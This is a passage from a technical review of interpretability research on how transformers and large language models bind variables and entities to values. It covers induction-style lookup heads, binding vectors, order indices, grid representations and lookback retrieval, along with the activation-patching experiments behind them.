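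They also used linear probes to test whether the model keeps a running table of all variables. When reading every variable's value from the end of each line, the probes got only 31% of the assigned variables right, even in the best layer. The model seems to store each value where the program uses it, although linear probes could miss a table that has a more complicated format or is spread over several positions.

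The training programs had chains of at most four assignments, but the model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 if the answer was not on the first two lines. The map of heads does not explain this result. If each step needed a later layer than the one before, the model would run out of layers on a chain of 13, so it may resolve several links in parallel. Long chains also make the test easier in one respect. In a program with 16 assignments, a chain of 13 leaves only three lines for distractors, so the model has few wrong numbers to choose from.

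A model that writes out its intermediate steps does not face the same limit. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute random programs one small step at a time. The model then correctly ran human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logic problems. The skill can therefore transfer to quite different programs, but correct outputs do not show how the model finds a variable's value at each step.

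### Shortcuts that survive training

The model keeps using the first-line shortcut after the general mechanism develops. If the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more assignments, the fully trained model copies the number straight to the final colon in layer 1, well before the heads in layers 6 to 9 could follow the chain. When Wu and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the colon just after layer 1, the answer changed in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1. This held from the second phase to the end of training. The second-line shortcut mattered only early in training.

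When the first number is wrong, the general mechanism overrides the shortcut, so the model is almost always right on programs like those in training. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, apparently because the shortcut had adapted to the training length. The general mechanism could have solved these programs, but the model relied on the shortcut instead. Failure on unusual inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general mechanism.

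### Reading the lookup from the weights

Patching shows where the 8 goes but not how a head matches one b with another. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used a model small enough to answer this from the weights. It has two layers with a single attention head each, and only the second layer has a multilayer perceptron. The task is to add two terms, either of which can be a number or a variable, and give the remainder after dividing by 59. For example, with c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, the model might have to compute f + 19, which is 36. It does so as follows:

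1. In the first layer, each assigned number takes in the name just before it, so the position of 17 now also contains f. The equals sign at the end of the sum takes in f and 19.
2. In the second layer, the f at the equals sign matches the f stored with 17. The head attends to that 17 and to the 19 in the sum, and copies both to the equals sign.
3. The multilayer perceptron adds the two numbers.

This is an induction head, except that the retrieved number goes to the perceptron instead of directly to the output. The perceptron performs the same function whether a number comes from an assignment or from the sum itself. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the circuit and gave it pairs of numbers, it added 99.94% of them correctly.

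The table of match scores between variable names is close to diagonal, so each name matches itself and hardly any other. But the model did not learn this for all names at once. During training, Exoo and colleagues kept some variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the model learned to look up variables in general, but it still failed completely when b was the second term, a position where it had never seen b. It learned to handle this case only between steps 14,500 and 16,000, and it eventually reached 99.6% accuracy on sums with variables in new positions. In another run, there was a similar delay when k was the first term. A circuit can therefore look general while still failing on one name, and an average over all names could easily hide that failure.

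### Why binding comes late and suddenly

In both of these models, binding arrived abruptly after easier skills. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose an explanation based on how attention learns. Let $s$ be a head's score for the token it should attend to, $A$ the attention weight that results from this score, and $L$ the model's error. The signal for changing the score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

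where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. The factor $A$ in front causes the trouble. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to an equals sign and 0.1% to the right variable, the signal for raising the variable's score is multiplied by 0.001. Frequent, easy patterns such as punctuation capture the attention first, and binding makes little progress until their hold weakens. Once the right token gets more attention, its learning signal grows too, which makes the change sudden.

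Zhao and Du tested whether easy patterns delay binding in a small transformer trained on variable assignments and sums. Binding appeared earlier when they blocked the learning signal from punctuation or removed punctuation from the data, and later when they added noise to the signal from variable names. These results support the idea. In the model that Wu and colleagues trained, however, binding competed mainly with the number on the first line rather than with punctuation, so the explanation would have to extend to shortcuts that Zhao and Du did not manipulate.

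### Algebra with tokens that change meaning

In all these tasks, the variables change their values from one text to the next, but the digit 8 always means 8. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes this fixed meaning. Its sequences consist of facts about groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. Each group has an identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. For each sequence, the experimenters pick one or more groups and assign their elements at random to 16 tokens. The token d may stand for 1 in one sequence and for a rotation of a square in another, so the model cannot store anything useful about d in its embedding.

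Take a group with the elements 0, 1, 2 and 3, in which 3 + 1 wraps around to 0. If k, d, p and m stand for these elements in that order, a short sequence could be:

```
dp = m,  km = m,  dd = p,  pm = d
```

The model sees only the letters. Depending on the next query, a different method gives the answer:

| Query | Method | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dp = | copying | The sequence contains dp = m. | m |
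| pd = | commutative copying | The sequence contains dp = m, and order does not matter in this group. | m |
| kd = | identity recognition | km = m shows that k is the identity, so it leaves d unchanged. | d |
| dm = | cancellation | dp = m and dd = p rule out m and p, and pm = d rules out d. Only k is left. | k |

Cancellation works because combining d with two different elements never gives the same result. Since dp is m, dm cannot also be m. The method also requires knowing which tokens belong to the group, because a sequence can contain facts about several groups.

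The main model has four layers with eight heads each and was trained on sequences of 200 facts. To test each method separately, Todd and colleagues built sequences in which that method could give the answer. They removed facts that allowed simple copying, except when testing copying itself. With 50 facts, the model's accuracy was 100% on copying, 98% on commutative copying, 99% on identity recognition and 97% on cancellation. Accuracy on cancellation fell to 76% with 200 facts.

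A fifth method uses associativity, the rule that (xy)z equals x(yz). Suppose the sequence above also contained dm = k, and the query were pp. Since p is dd, the answer is (dd)p = d(dp) = dm = k. The model got only about 60% of such problems right with 50 facts and 40% with 200, and some of these successes may come from ruling out wrong answers instead of chaining facts. Associativity was also the last skill to improve in training, and it remained weak in most of the larger and smaller models that Todd and colleagues tried. In the variable programs, following a chain is the whole task, but in the algebra task the other methods already solve most problems, so there is less pressure to learn to chain facts.

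### How the algebra model copies and eliminates

A single attention head, 3.6, does most of the copying. Todd and colleagues took its output from sequences that contained the queried fact and inserted it into sequences where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also had the strongest effect for commutative copying, at 0.48.

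The head copies even when copying is not justified. Some of the training groups describe the symmetries of regular polygons, and in these groups xy and yx can differ. When only the reversed fact was available in these groups, the head favored the right answer 32.5% of the time but the token it was attending to 97% of the time. When the experimenters added a false copy of the queried fact, the head promoted both the true and the false answer. Other parts of the model therefore have to correct the head when order matters.

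Identity recognition combines two simpler operations. For the query kd, head 3.1 promotes both k and d as answers, and head 3.6 suppresses k because earlier facts show that it is the identity. Todd and colleagues triggered the first operation on other queries by shifting the output of the last attention layer in a particular direction. The model then gave both letters of the query nearly equal scores. When they added a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, head 3.6 suppressed that letter.

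For cancellation, the experimenters looked for one set of directions that represents the tokens in the group and another that represents the tokens already ruled out. Replacing the activations along the first set with those from another sequence changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases. They optimized these directions to have this effect, so the result is less direct than the one for the copying head. It does show that the information about group membership can be changed separately from the information about which tokens are ruled out.

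None of these operations requires a token to have a lasting meaning. In the model of Exoo and colleagues, by contrast, numbers keep the same meaning in every sequence, and the perceptron adds them using wave-like patterns stored in its weights, in which each number has a fixed place. Transformers can thus learn to calculate with stored meanings or to reason from relations in the text, depending on what the training data allow.

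### New rules, new combinations and new names

The algebra model also handled groups missing from its training data. Training included two of the five groups with eight elements, and accuracy on the other three was close to perfect, even when copying was impossible. The model did much worse on structures that break the rules of groups. When a structure had no rules beyond a table of results, the model failed almost completely on problems it could not solve by copying, as any solver would, because the other facts don't determine the answer. On structures that obey cancellation but not associativity, it reached at most 50% accuracy overall, but up to 100% on the problems that cancellation can solve. This is good evidence that the model uses cancellation as a general method rather than relying on memorized groups.

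This transfer involves new rules for familiar tokens. All 16 letters occurred throughout training, as did all 26 variables in the programs of Wu and colleagues, so both studies test reassigned names rather than unseen tokens. Withholding certain pairs of variables and numbers, or keeping b out of one position in a sum, makes the test harder but still uses names with trained embeddings. Standard transformers often fail when given a name that never appeared in training. The mechanisms in these small models may be content-independent only for names seen in training.

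### Remembering the type of a variable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for binding in models trained on ordinary Python code instead of artificial programs. They forced most of the weights to be zero so that each component had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each task, they then removed as many components as possible by freezing them at their average activation, leaving only a small circuit.

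One task requires the model to remember the type of a variable called current. If the code starts with `current = set()`, the right continuation after a later "current" is `.add`, which adds an item to a set. If it starts with `current = ""`, which makes the variable a string of text, the right continuation is `+=`. Gao and colleagues concluded from the circuit that the model uses two heads:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of `set()` or `""`.
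2. When "current" occurs again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that position and copies the type to the end of the text.

This is the same kind of lookup as in the model that adds numbers. The name is copied to the position of the value, where a later head finds it. The circuit is useful evidence because the model learned it from real code, not from data designed to require binding. But the variable is named "current" in every example, so the experiment does not show whether the heads would work for any variable or depend on features of that word.

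Circuits found in this way may also not describe what the full model does. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication posted on LessWrong, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computations. Gao and colleagues caution that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test. A circuit can solve the task on its own even if the full model normally solves it another way.

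### From small models to language models

Experiments with small models settle one part of the old dispute about symbols in networks by showing that a transformer with no built-in memory for variables can learn, through ordinary training, to store values under names and retrieve them. However, Wu and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the training data. In early experiments with simpler programs, their models solved the task without real binding, for example by choosing the value at the end of the longest chain. They designed the final programs to make such shortcuts fail.

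Ordinary text isn't designed to rule out shortcuts. In most code and prose, names carry information, the nearest value is often the right one, and long chains of references are rare. A large language model could learn the same lookup as the small transformers, a different one, or a collection of shortcuts that works well enough. It also has many more attention heads, so several mechanisms can each handle part of the task.

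Zhao and Du searched for binding heads in larger models by measuring how strongly each head attends from a variable's use in code to its definition. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, they switched off the eight heads that did this most strongly. Accuracy at filling in missing variable names in Python fell from 89.0% to 85.3%, compared with 88.2% when they switched off eight random heads. The selected heads contribute, but the model kept most of its ability without them. The experiment does not show whether these heads match names, positions or something else. Finding out requires intervening on the bindings inside pretrained models, including the circuits that follow assignments as they change.

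## Interventions in language models: vectors that tie attributes to entities

Large language models can keep entities paired with their attributes by adding matching vectors, called binding vectors, to both. When researchers swap these vectors, the models answer as if the text had paired the words differently. Later experiments suggest that the vectors mainly encode the order in which the pairs appear. The same vectors work for many different names, but the studies have used only ordinary words and letters that were already in the models' training data.

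### The binding task

Feng and Steinhardt studied texts that pair several entities with attributes and then ask about one of the entities. Most of their experiments used Meta's 30-billion-parameter model LLaMA-30b and texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The names and countries varied at random, and each was a single token.

Their hypothesis is that the model numbers the pairs, starting from 0, and marks both members of a pair with its number. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's number and looks for the attribute with the same number. The numbers take the form of vectors. If pair $k$ consists of the entity $e$ and the attribute $a$, the activations at the two words are

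$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The content vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ depend only on the words, and the binding vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend only on the pair's index $k$. Because entities and attributes have separate binding vectors, the model must be able to match $b_E(k)$ with $b_A(k)$.

The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained stores a variable's name at its value. A language model that did the same would store Bob's name at the word Thailand. A model that uses binding vectors instead stores the same number at both Bob and Thailand.

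### Factorizability

The hypothesis implies that an experimenter can exchange one word's activations for another's without disturbing the pairing, as long as the two words have the same pair number. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. Suppose that a second text has Carol living in the capital of Japan and Dave in the capital of Italy. They copied activations, in all layers at once, from one text to the corresponding place in the other:

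- With Japan's activations in place of France's, the model put Alice in Tokyo and still put Bob in Bangkok.
- With Carol's activations in place of Alice's, it put Carol in Paris.
- With both replacements, it put Carol in Tokyo. When asked about Alice, it gave all the candidate cities roughly equal probability.

The most informative result is that the model connected Japan with Alice, although Japan's activations came from a text in which Japan belonged to Carol. If the activations had contained Carol's name, the model would have had no reason to make this connection, so they must identify the owner in a way that fits Alice as well as Carol.

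### Position independence

Token position could do this, because Carol appears at the same position in her text as Alice does in hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this possibility in LLaMA models, where each attention head takes token positions into account when it compares a query with a key. The models do not add position to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its activations.

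The researchers moved the two names one token at a time until the names had swapped positions, then did the same with the countries. If the model paired words by token position, each swap should have reversed its answers. Moving the names made almost no difference, and moving the countries had a small, gradual effect that favored whichever country came later, no matter which person the question was about.

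Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a general bias toward later words. To correct for it when measuring accuracy, they subtract each answer slot's median score across all texts and questions before comparing the scores of the possible answers.

The test changes a word's apparent position only when the model attends back to it. The model has already computed the word's activations from the original text, so those activations could still encode whether the word came first or second.

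### Swapping the binding vectors

The most direct test is to change the binding vectors and leave the content alone. Researchers cannot observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ separately, but they can estimate the difference between them:

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt did this by taking each attribute's mean activation over 500 samples and subtracting the first attribute's mean from the second's. The countries are random, so their content vectors cancel out. The same method gives $\Delta_E$ for the names.

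Adding $\Delta_A$ to France changes its pair number from 0 to 1, and subtracting $\Delta_A$ from Thailand changes its number from 1 to 0. Alice still has the number 0, so she should now match Thailand, and the model should answer Bangkok. Swapping the names' numbers instead should have the same effect, and swapping both the names' and the countries' numbers should restore the original pairing. The table shows the pair number of each word after each change. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right according to the unaltered text.

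| Vectors swapped | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Expected city for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Paris | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paris | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Damage to the model's memory would instead have pushed accuracy toward 50%, since there are two possible answers. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

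Estimates of this kind assume that binding information adds linearly. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that they may be too low if the mechanism is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. The reversal in this experiment was almost complete, so any underestimate would be small.

Models also use the swapped pairing in further reasoning. A harder task for the larger LLaMA-65b added facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asked which color Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 73% for the first person and 79% for the second. It fell to between 24% and 28% when only the entities' or only the attributes' vectors were swapped, and recovered to 71% and 77% when both were.

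Feng and Steinhardt also used texts that combine three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and asked for the country, the hobby or the name. Swapping the vectors on one side of the pairing left accuracy at 3% or less in every version, and swapping them on both sides restored it to at least 99%. Countries and hobbies can therefore serve as the entity, just as people can.

### A space of binding vectors

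Feng and Steinhardt tested whether LLaMA-13b has a fixed list of binding vectors, one for each pair number. They first gave both pairs in a text the same binding vector, and the model's accuracy fell to chance. They then added various mixtures of the vectors that distinguish the second and third pairs from the first.

Accuracy recovered whenever the two pairs received sufficiently different mixtures, including mixtures with negative weights, but stayed near 50% when the mixtures were almost the same. Binding vectors thus form a continuous subspace, and the model distinguishes pairs by their distance within it. Smolensky's tensor products similarly confuse roles with similar vectors when a lookup uses the role's own vector.

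The subspace is not specific to countries. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the binding vectors in texts with three people and three countries, and substituted differences measured in other tasks. They then asked the usual questions about cities, where guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Source of the vectors | Example of the source text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
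| Same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 88% |
| Names listed before countries | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 87% |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple. | 80% |
| Colored shapes | The square is green. | 71% |
| Biographies | A name followed by a sentence about the person's career | 47% |
| Random vectors | None | 31% |
| No replacement | None | 30% |

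In the version that lists the names first, both countries share a sentence with both people, so the vectors cannot simply mark which words belong to the same sentence. The biographies probably did worst because each attribute spans many tokens, while the method measures a vector at only one token.

The swaps also worked in other models from the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a family of open models for research. The swaps were more effective in larger models, and the smallest models did not show the mechanism.

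These results are strong evidence that the binding vectors themselves are content-independent. A vector averaged over many names works on individual texts, and the accuracies are so close to 0% and 100% that few names, if any, could behave differently, as one variable did for a time in the adding model of Exoo and colleagues.

But the model also has to connect the Bob in the question with the Bob in the text, which requires recognizing the name. Tests with familiar one-token names do not show whether the model could do this with an unseen token.

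### Direct binding

Not every task uses binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt also studied multiple-choice questions in which the options come first. The model then reads a film review and must give the letter for its sentiment. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA with extra training in following instructions. They compared two lists of options:

```
C: Negative          A: Negative
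A: Positive          C: Positive
```

They copied activations from the end of each line in one list to the same place in the other. Copying just the activations at the last part of the option words and the space after them was enough to reverse the model's choice of letter almost completely.

Binding vectors cannot explain this result. "Negative" comes first in both lists, so its content and pair number are the same in both, and copying the activations should have changed nothing. The activations at the end of the word must therefore contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

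Direct binding resembles the way Wu and colleagues' model stores a variable's name with its value. It could still be content-independent, because one attention head might copy any label to the option beside it. The experiment does not show whether it is, since it used one model and only the labels A to E.

### Pair numbers and order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that any pair numbers in binding vectors come from the order index, which is an item's rank in the text. They used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes labelled with letters. For each text, they recorded Llama2-7B's activations at the box letter in the question.

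They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by order index. Boxes with the same index were close together even though their letters and contents differed.

To see whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the activation of the first box along it in equal steps. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. When asked what Box Z contains, the model answered as follows:

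| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object with that rank | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The mistake at step 3 occurs because each rank occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within the same range or skips the next one.

A second method replaces fixed steps with measured differences. Let $B$ be the matrix that projects an activation onto the order subspace, and let $s_k$ be the average difference, after projection, between the box with index $k$ and the first box, which has index 0. The edited activation of the first box is then

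$$x' = x + \alpha B^{\top} s_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This raised the score of the object in box $k$, as the hypothesis predicts.

Editing along the order direction also worked with five other templates, in which people sell, apply, move, bring or push things. The templates used 523 names and 224 objects, each a single token, so the results are evidence of content independence across a large set of familiar names. The researchers found similar order directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

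These experiments do not establish that the order index and the binding vector are the same thing. Feng and Steinhardt changed activations in the text, whereas Dai and colleagues changed them in the question and did not directly observe how the index and the vector relate. Dai and colleagues also found that the model encodes order even when there is nothing to bind. In texts that mention an object and a box without relating them, the ranks of the object and the box along the order direction agreed almost as closely as in the normal texts.

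Counting alone would also fail when several objects share a box, because the fourth object might then be in the second box. In such texts, objects still tended to lie closer to their own box than to other boxes along the order direction. The model therefore seems to adjust the ranks, at least somewhat, to reflect the pairing.

### Rank is not token position

An order index is compatible with position independence because an entity's rank is distinct from its token position. Box M is the second box whether it appears ten tokens into the text or a hundred. If Bob's activations already encode that he came second, changing his apparent token position does not erase that information.

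Dai and colleagues separated rank from token position in three ways:

- They repeated a fixed sentence about another box so that boxes of different ranks fell at the same token position. The direction still sorted the boxes by rank.
- They put filler phrases of various lengths at the start, which shifted every later token but left the ranks alone. Values along the direction were strongly correlated with rank and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.
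- They inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. If one step along the direction meant moving a fixed number of tokens, it should have led to an interjection. It still led to the next object.

These tests leave unclear what the model counts, because the texts usually contain equal numbers of pairs, boxes and sentences. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Here Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact.

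Zhou estimated vectors that shift a model's answer from one rank to another, and applied them to texts of this kind. Vectors chosen by the order of the facts gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 34% in Gemma-3-4B and 12% in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors chosen by the order of the names never gave the predicted answer, so the order index in these models counts facts rather than names.

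### One order vector for many texts

In the same study, Zhou tested content independence more strictly by estimating the vectors on one set of names and foods and applying them to another. Each text contained four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou measured how the residual stream at the last token before the answer changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many texts.

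Adding the average change from the first fact to the second should make the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth". To find out how much any edit at this point could achieve, Zhou also replaced the whole residual stream vector with the one the same text produces when the question is about Freya.

| Model | Average change from other texts | Vector from the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
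| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the intended answer, across all twelve possible switches between four facts. Random vectors worked in at most 0.01% of cases. Vectors computed from the questions alone never worked in a similar test, so the effect does not come from the names in the question.

In Qwen, most of the information that selects a fact is the same across names and foods. In Llama, the shared vector changed only about a third of the answers, while the vector from the same text changed almost all of them. Much of the information Llama uses at this point therefore depends on the particular text, or at least takes a form that an average does not capture.

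The relation between the entity and the attribute matters little. A vector estimated only from sentences about eating, once rescaled, worked nearly as well in texts about owning animals, visiting cities or playing instruments as the vectors estimated for those relations. The difference was less than five percentage points in every model.

Zhou also traced the order index through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. At 5 billion tokens, the model's state after a question depended on the person named. By 42 billion tokens, it depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. Training on ordinary text is evidently enough for a model to learn this representation, which appears before the model can use it reliably.

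The vectors for later ranks are closer together. This may help explain why order-based retrieval in Gemma-2-2B works well at the ends of a list but poorly in the middle, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports.

### What attention heads compare

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare binding vectors. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for such comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They used texts that describe nine objects in lettered boxes, and selected heads that often attend to the correct box when the model answers a question.

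They computed the covariance between a head's queries and the keys of boxes whose rank matches the object in the question, then subtracted the covariance for boxes whose rank does not match. The difference isolates the part of the query and key used to compare order. A similar contrast, using copies of the texts with a different object in the question, isolates the part used to compare the objects themselves.

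In Llama, the order comparison usually took up two or three dimensions and the object comparison nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these components between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either component moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it.

This supports the speculation about heads but also shows that order is not the only cue. The order component seems content-independent, because it worked for objects the researchers had not used to find it. The object component depends on the object's identity, but that alone does not make it content-dependent, as induction heads show.

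### A grid of entities and relations

One number per pair is not enough when an entity has several attributes. For example, a text might say that a radio was manufactured in Japan, designed in Brazil and exported to France. If the model only links all three countries to the radio, it cannot determine where the radio was designed.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models give each attribute two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Their texts have up to three entities and four relations, as in this example:

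| | 1. Manufactured in | 2. Designed in | 3. Exported to | 4. Banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Boot** | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| **2. Radio** | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| **3. Chair** | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

The models read this information as a short story that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a template. There were 1,000 stories in each of five domains, including countries, cities and jobs. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at each attribute and labelled them with the two indices. France, for example, has the label (2, 3).

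They then used partial least squares regression, a method that finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the labels. Two to five directions in the middle layers were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. Plotted along the two strongest directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

### Steering a model across the grid

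To check that the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues also intervened on it. They phrased the questions as analogies to keep the model from copying an answer from a matching sentence. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. The question was roughly, "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" The model has to take the relation from Perm and the entity from Jose to get Berlin.

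The researchers shifted the relation index at the word corresponding to Perm, the entity index at the word corresponding to Jose, or either index at the last token of the question. Each shift lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the attribute in the target cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

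These interventions show that the grid directions influence the answer. But the steering results are changes in scores, so they are weaker than the near-complete reversals Feng and Steinhardt obtained by swapping binding vectors.

### Order or meaning

The regression's numeric labels are not evidence that the model counts relations. In the published examples from the country domain, "manufactured in" is always relation 1 and "designed in" is always relation 2, so a direction that encodes the relation's meaning would predict its number just as well as one that encodes order.

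Dai and colleagues tested whether the subspace contains information about meaning, using texts in which some relations were similar. In one version, a person works in two jobs and dislikes two others, so the relations form two pairs. In other versions, the first three or the last three relations were alike. Attributes with similar relations had similar positions in the subspace, and the grouping changed with the version. A pure counter would have produced the same pattern each time, so the subspace must contain some information about meaning. Sentence breaks may also have contributed, because some fell where the meaning changed.

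In another test, the researchers left the first entity's description unchanged and shuffled the order of the other two entities' attributes. The grid kept its overall shape, and a regression from the shuffled texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the indices of the original texts. Dai and colleagues take this to mean that each relation keeps the index it receives when the text introduces it. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the direction encoded the relation's meaning. Texts that introduce "banned in" first could distinguish between the two explanations.

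The evidence for content independence is stronger for entities. Any product can come first in the country texts, so the entity index cannot be a fixed property of the word.

The grid also depends on the subject matter. A regression fitted in one domain often predicted the indices in another domain poorly. Adding a translation vector, the average difference between activations in the two domains, greatly improved the predictions. Dai and colleagues conclude that the domains share a common structure. But they define a separate translation vector for each cell, so choosing the vector that helps to predict an attribute's indices requires already knowing those indices. They acknowledge that the translation vectors may contain information about the indices.

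On a dataset of real documents, the method predicted the indices better for those that closely resembled the training documents than for others.

### Grid or list

One case in Zhou's experiments is relevant to the grid, although Zhou designed it to test the order index. The original texts say what Alice eats, what she carries, what Bob eats and what he carries, in that order. Zhou measured the vector for switching from a question about one person to the same question about the other and applied it to texts that state the four facts in two different orders.

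In one of the two new orders, Alice is still the first person and eating is still the first relation. Texts in that order make up half of all cases, so the old vector should have worked in at least half if the model located facts by the order in which people and relations first appear. In Qwen, the old vector gave the intended answer in only 9% of all cases, while a vector chosen according to the facts' new ranks gave it in 70%. The model seems to have treated the facts as a single list rather than a grid of people and relations.

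Other results from the same study do suggest a second index. In texts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David.", the model's state after a question depends on both which fact the question is about and whether it asks for the person who loves or the person who is loved. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports another index, for the setting in which an attribute holds, such as a character's beliefs.

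A model could contain both a list and a grid. Dai and colleagues found the grid mainly at the attributes in the text, whereas Zhou edited the last token before the answer. An attribute could carry information about its entity and relation, while the model selects a fact by its rank when answering the question. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text, so their results do not yet show which representation a model relies on when it has both.

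## Interventions in language models: how a bound item is retrieved

To answer a question about a bound item, a language model first identifies which item to fetch, then copies it in later layers. It can identify the item by its rank in the text, by its associated name, or by a direct pointer to it. Models combine these methods, relying less on rank for items in the middle of a long list. Once the model has matched the question to the text, retrieval by rank does not use names. Retrieval by name gives a sharper signal, but some evidence suggests it makes models more likely to confuse similar names.

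### Addresses, pointers and payloads

A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it cannot prepare the right answer in advance. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a mechanism that avoids this problem, which they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information, such as an order index, to two places:

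- One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream next to the content that a question might ask for. This content is the payload.
- The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place that needs the content, such as the end of the question.

An attention head then forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The matching address gets most of the attention, and the head copies the payload beside it. The pointer and the matching address only need a high dot product after the head applies its query and key matrices, so they don't have to be identical.

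A lookback resembles an induction head, but its address and pointer are both copied from an earlier source, whereas an induction head's query comes from a later occurrence of the same token.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* indirectly supports the idea that models return to the source of a binding when a question requires it. In texts that give two entities different colors, an entity's own colors were only slightly easier to decode at its token than the other entity's colors, and this difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

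### A task about beliefs

Prakash and colleagues tested the idea with short stories about what people believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes.

The researchers tested 15 models and chose Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, all trained to follow instructions, because they answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Most of the 15 were less reliable. Each intervention used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how successful models get the right answer and may not explain why weaker models fail.

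According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers the question about Carla and the cup with two lookbacks:

1. The binding lookback finds the rank of the right drink. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container. The model has copied these two order indices to the word "coffee" as an address, and the payload is coffee's own index, "second drink". The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question provide the matching pointer.
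2. The answer lookback finds the drink itself. The index "second drink" now serves as a pointer to the word "coffee", and the payload is the word.

### Beer instead of coffee

If this account is right, there should be layers in which the end of the prompt contains the rank of the answer but not yet the answer. To find them, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains. They copied the residual stream at the last token of this prompt into the same place in the original one, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B, the result depended on the layer:

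| Layer of the patch | Model's answer | Information in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | The answer is the first drink. |
| After 56 | tea | The answer is tea. |

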